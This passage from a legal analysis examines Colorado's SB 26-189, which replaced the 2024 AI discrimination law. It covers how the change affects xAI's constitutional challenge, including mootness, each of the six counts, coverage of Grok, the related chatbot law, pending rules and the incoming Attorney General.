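Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties. If he thinks a company can cure a violation, he must give it notice and 60 days to do so, unless the company violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. This right to cure expires in 2030. For the 2026–27 fiscal year, half of which falls before the law takes effect, the legislature gave his department $46,190 and assumed it would need 0.4 of a full-time post. These figures give little reason to think legislators expected many prosecutions.

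### What the legislature dropped

The law firm Davis Polk lists the duty of reasonable care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments among the controversial elements that SB 26-189 omits. The new law also drops the presumption of reasonable care, which had softened that duty. Developers no longer have to publish a statement about how they manage discrimination risks or warn the Attorney General when they find that a system has probably discriminated.

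The legislature replaced the duty of care with a section on lawsuits under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. Developers and deployers may be liable in these lawsuits, and courts must divide fault between them. A developer is liable only if the customer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised or contracted for, and the tool materially influenced the unlawful decision. Neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own part in the discrimination to the other.

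The new law has nothing like the old law's diversity exception. It doesn't mention diversity or historical discrimination, and it doesn't define algorithmic discrimination, so there is no definition to make an exception to. It also doesn't count advertising or marketing as consequential decisions, so an employer that uses AI to find new places to advertise a job is probably outside the law, whether it wants a more diverse pool of applicants or just a larger one.

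### Did the lawsuit cause the change?

The content of the new law came more from the governor's working group than from xAI. An account on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, describes several parts of the group's proposal that reappear in SB 26-189, including a three-year record-keeping rule, a single combined notice for credit decisions, and a provision that lets schools use their existing procedures under federal student-privacy law. The group made its proposal on 17 March, 23 days before xAI sued.

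The lawsuit may well have helped the replacement law pass when it did, though the dates alone cannot prove it. No legislator had introduced the proposal when xAI sued. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws, the bill was before the legislature by 1 May, four days after the court halted enforcement. It passed on 12 May, and Polis signed it two days later. Legislators were also running out of time before the old law was due to start, but a similar deadline in 2025 had produced only a postponement. The lawsuit could have made the difference between a second postponement and a new law.

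Senator Rodriguez, who introduced SB24-205, was also a lead sponsor of its replacement, and Representative Titone backed both, so the change doesn't look like a defeat of the old law's sponsors by its opponents. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported that the new bill had broad bipartisan support and was the first Polis signed after the session, although he had 30 days to act on it.

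The argument then moved to the rules. The privacy group EPIC, with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, asked the department to strengthen them, and EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams testified at the public hearing on 26 October. Technology, banking and other business groups wanted looser rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that they complained of conflicts with existing laws and too little time to prepare.

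### When a repeal ends a lawsuit

A federal court can decide a case only while the parties have a real dispute. If a state repeals the challenged law, a plaintiff who asked only for protection against future enforcement usually has nothing more to gain from the suit, and the court dismisses it as moot. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. City of New York* (2020), gun owners challenged a city rule that stopped them from taking handguns to second homes and shooting ranges outside the city. The city and the state changed the rules while the case was before the Supreme Court, which held that the claim against the old rule was moot because the owners had got what they asked for.

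A lawsuit can continue after the law it challenges is replaced if the new law is similar enough to the old one. In *Northeastern Florida Contractors v. Jacksonville* (1993), contractors challenged an ordinance that reserved 10% of the city's contract spending for minority-owned firms. Soon after the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, Jacksonville repealed the ordinance and passed another, which covered only women and Black people and offered several ways to meet its goals. The Court refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that a city could otherwise escape any lawsuit by making insignificant changes to its law. The new ordinance did less harm, but it disadvantaged the contractors "in the same fundamental way". Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented because she thought the two ordinances differed too much for the case to continue.

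The Tenth Circuit used the same test in *Citizens for Responsible Government v. Davidson* (2000), after Colorado rewrote parts of its campaign-finance law during a lawsuit. SB 26-189 differs from SB24-205 much more than Jacksonville's second ordinance differed from its first, so a judge would probably have to apply the test separately to each of xAI's counts.

SB24-205's duties were to begin on 30 June 2026, but its replacement does not repeal it until 1 January 2027. On paper, the old law applies for six months in which the stay prevents the Attorney General from enforcing it. A general Colorado statute preserves penalties for violations committed before a repeal, so xAI could argue that it still needs protection for those months, especially since dismissing the case would also end the stay. A binding promise from the Attorney General not to pursue those violations would probably remove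 that argument.

If the whole case became moot, xAI, which has only an agreed stay, would probably have to pay its own lawyers. The Supreme Court held in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025) that even plaintiffs who win a preliminary injunction cannot recover their fees as the winning side if the state repeals the law before a final judgment.

### The six counts against the new law

| Count | What happens to its target | Could xAI replead it? |
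|---|---|---|
| I. Speech: duty of care | The duty is gone; developers can still face ordinary discrimination lawsuits | Only as a much broader attack on discrimination law |
| II. Speech: disclosure | Documents for deployers remain; the public statement and warnings to the Attorney General are gone | Yes, but against the part that is easiest to defend |
| III. Reach outside Colorado | Colorado residents are still covered wherever they are, but developers owe duties only to deployers | Yes, with a new example |
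| IV. Burden on commerce | The burden is much smaller; a new exemption favours health-care providers located in Colorado | Yes, partly on a new ground |
| V. Vagueness | Most of the terms xAI attacked are gone; "materially influence" is new | Yes, depending on the final rules |
| VI. Equal protection | The diversity exception is gone | Hardly |

xAI could most naturally renew its challenge to the disclosure requirements, because it would still have to write documents that it might prefer not to write. But Colorado already had its strongest argument for requiring disclosure of information that a business needs to use a product it buys. The new law also does not expressly require developers to say how they test for bias or reduce it. A statement of known risks might have to mention bias, but it would not have to apply the definition of algorithmic discrimination that xAI rejects.

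The rules could revive the old dispute. In its notice of the October hearing, the Colorado Department of Law asked whether developers should have to disclose any tests they performed, including the methods and results, and whether developers that did no testing should have to say so. The August draft contained no such requirement. If the final rules include one, Count II will be much closer to the claim xAI filed.

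The new law no longer imposes a duty on xAI in the example from Count III, a Denver skier treated by a Utah clinic. SB24-205's duty of care protected consumers directly, so xAI could owe it to the skier. Under SB 26-189, a developer owes documents only to deployers, and a clinic that does business only in Utah is not a deployer because a deployer must do business in Colorado. The definition of a consumer still depends mainly on residence, so a national lender with Colorado customers might owe a notice to a Denver resident it turned down at an Ohio branch. But that duty falls on the lender, and xAI would add little to its case by objecting to it, since xAI would already owe the lender the same documents for its customers in Denver.

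The burden xAI describes in Count IV was mostly the cost of changing Grok nationwide, which writing documents does not require. However, xAI can now point to a second state's rules, because California's regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, compares the two. California covers only tools that substantially replace human decision-making, while Colorado also covers tools that guide or assist it. California requires more information in the notice before a decision, and Colorado's more detailed notice comes after an adverse decision. The rules differ but do not conflict, since a company can satisfy both with some extra paperwork.

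The replacement law, SB 26-189, also gives xAI a new argument. It exempts most organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, and the contractors that serve them, except in employment decisions. But a health-care provider qualifies only if it operates "from a location within Colorado". A Denver hospital would therefore be exempt, while a Utah company that treats Denver patients by video would not. If both bought Grok, xAI might owe documents only to the Utah company. Courts applying the dormant Commerce Clause are most skeptical of laws that openly treat out-of-state businesses worse. Colorado could answer that it already supervises its own hospitals in other ways, and a judge might prefer that a health-care provider bring the complaint.

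For Count V, the legislature removed "reasonable care", "credible report" and "historical discrimination" along with the duties and the exception that contained them. The new dispute is over what "materially influence" means. In its notice, the department proposed two definitions and asked the public to choose between them. The first excludes an output as trivial only if its effect is trifling or incidental, while the second may exclude it if other factors played "a significantly larger role". Suppose an employer bases 90% of its hiring score on interviews and 10% on Grok's assessment. The first definition would cover Grok's assessment because it could decide a close contest, but the second might not cover it.

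The interim draft adopts the second definition, which the Chamber of Commerce supports. But Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber, objects to an accompanying presumption. If the person deciding has seen the tool's output and reaches a result consistent with it, the draft presumes that the tool influenced the decision unless the company rebuts this. The presumption would thus apply even to a careful recruiter who independently agrees with an accurate tool. Crenshaw says this confuses correlation with causation.

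xAI could argue that a phrase is vague if its own enforcer had to offer the public two meanings. The second definition even equates a trivial factor with one that is not "a substantial factor", the phrase that xAI attacked in the old law. But courts generally count a clarifying rule in a law's favour, and this time the rules should exist before anyone can face a penalty. Unlike its predecessor, the act also tells the Attorney General that he may clarify this particular term with presumptions and examples.

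Counts I and VI are in the worst position. The legislature replaced the preventive duty with liability for unlawful discrimination, which is roughly the less restrictive alternative whose existence would have hurt Colorado's defense under strict scrutiny. xAI could argue that fear of discrimination lawsuits still pressures it to change Grok's answers, but it would then be challenging laws that apply to every employer and lender, and an injunction against the Attorney General would not stop private people from suing under them.

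The Justice Department has the same problem, since it relied only on equal protection. It could use its disparate-impact theory to challenge the new section on discrimination lawsuits, but that section does not require companies to monitor their results or correct disparities, the requirements that the department said compelled discrimination. If xAI drops Count VI, the department would lose the claim that gave it a right to enter the case, though it could amend its own complaint or sue separately.

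### Does the new law still cover Grok?

xAI would have to show again that the law arguably applies to it. That has become harder, because a developer owes documents only where someone marketed or licensed its tool to influence consequential decisions. Colorado could argue that Grok's developer took itself out of the law in August, when it extended its ban on high-stakes automated decisions to businesses. xAI could reply that some of its business customers' decisions aren't fully automated.

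The technology industry's requests could weaken xAI's position further. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, asked the department to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law if a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person consults the output. Most of the uses of Grok that xAI describes would then fall outside the law. By contrast, the draft rules would involve model developers such as xAI when a customer builds an application on their language model and sells it for consequential decisions. The customer would have to obtain the developer's documents, as far as possible, and pass them on.

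A second Colorado law, House Bill 26-1263, affects the public chatbot more directly and also takes effect on 1 January. According to the Colorado Attorney General's web page *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, operators of conversational AI must estimate users' ages, tell them that they are dealing with AI, protect teenagers from sexually explicit content and have a procedure for users at risk of suicide. They must also report to the Attorney General every year. The law does not concern discrimination, and xAI's complaint does not challenge it.

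It is unclear whether the stay covers the chatbot law. The order extends to legislation from the 2026 session "replacing or amending SB24-205," and the chatbot law adds to the part of Colorado's statutes that SB24-205 created, so xAI could argue that the stay applies. Colorado would answer that the parties meant a new version of the discrimination law, not every bill that adds to the same part of the statutes. Colorado's reading seems more natural.

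### The rules, the deadline and the next Attorney General

The statute requires the Attorney General to adopt rules on notices and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. Apparently no final version had appeared by early December, so xAI's 28 days to file its motion and amended complaint have not begun. That would explain why the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket shows neither filing. If the Attorney General adopts the rules on the last permitted day, xAI will have until 29 January.

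An apparent numbering error in the new law could expose some of the department's rules to challenge. The legislature made three subsections effective as soon as Polis signed the bill, apparently so that rulemaking could start. Two of them concern rules, but the third is about joining parties to lawsuits. The subsection just before that one contains the general power to make rules, and it takes effect only on 1 January. Perhaps for this reason, the department cites SB24-205's rulemaking power as well as the new law's. An opponent could still argue that the department lacked authority to adopt some rules, such as those on developers' documents. That question of state law would go to a Colorado court, because federal courts do not order state officials to follow their own state's law.

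Companies will have to comply from 1 January, although the stay postpones enforcement. People who sue under Colorado's discrimination laws can rely on the new section from the same date. Two law firms attach conditions to that date that are not in the law's text, which could mislead companies about when their duties begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives the date as 1 January "unless delayed by x.AI's pending legal challenge", and Davis Polk says it depends on the Attorney General finishing the rules.

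The Attorney General will have to wait longer, because the right to cure is in addition to the stay. If the court refuses an injunction on 1 June 2027, the ruling date in the earlier example, a company that received notice of a curable violation on 16 June would have until 15 August to fix it.

By then Jena Griswold, Colorado's Democratic secretary of state, will be Attorney General. She defeated the Republican Michael Allen in the November election, as KOAA's *Democrat Jena Griswold projected to become Colorado’s next Attorney General* (2026) reported on election night and Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold* also states. Her term begins on 12 January 2027, when federal procedural rules will automatically make her the defendant in place of Weiser. She could defend the new law more vigorously than he defended the old one, or negotiate with xAI.

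Weiser, whom xAI sued, won the election for governor and will succeed Polis (Paul, 2026, *Democrat Phil Weiser easily beats Republican Victor Marx*). If legislators amend the law again, he will decide whether to sign the bill.
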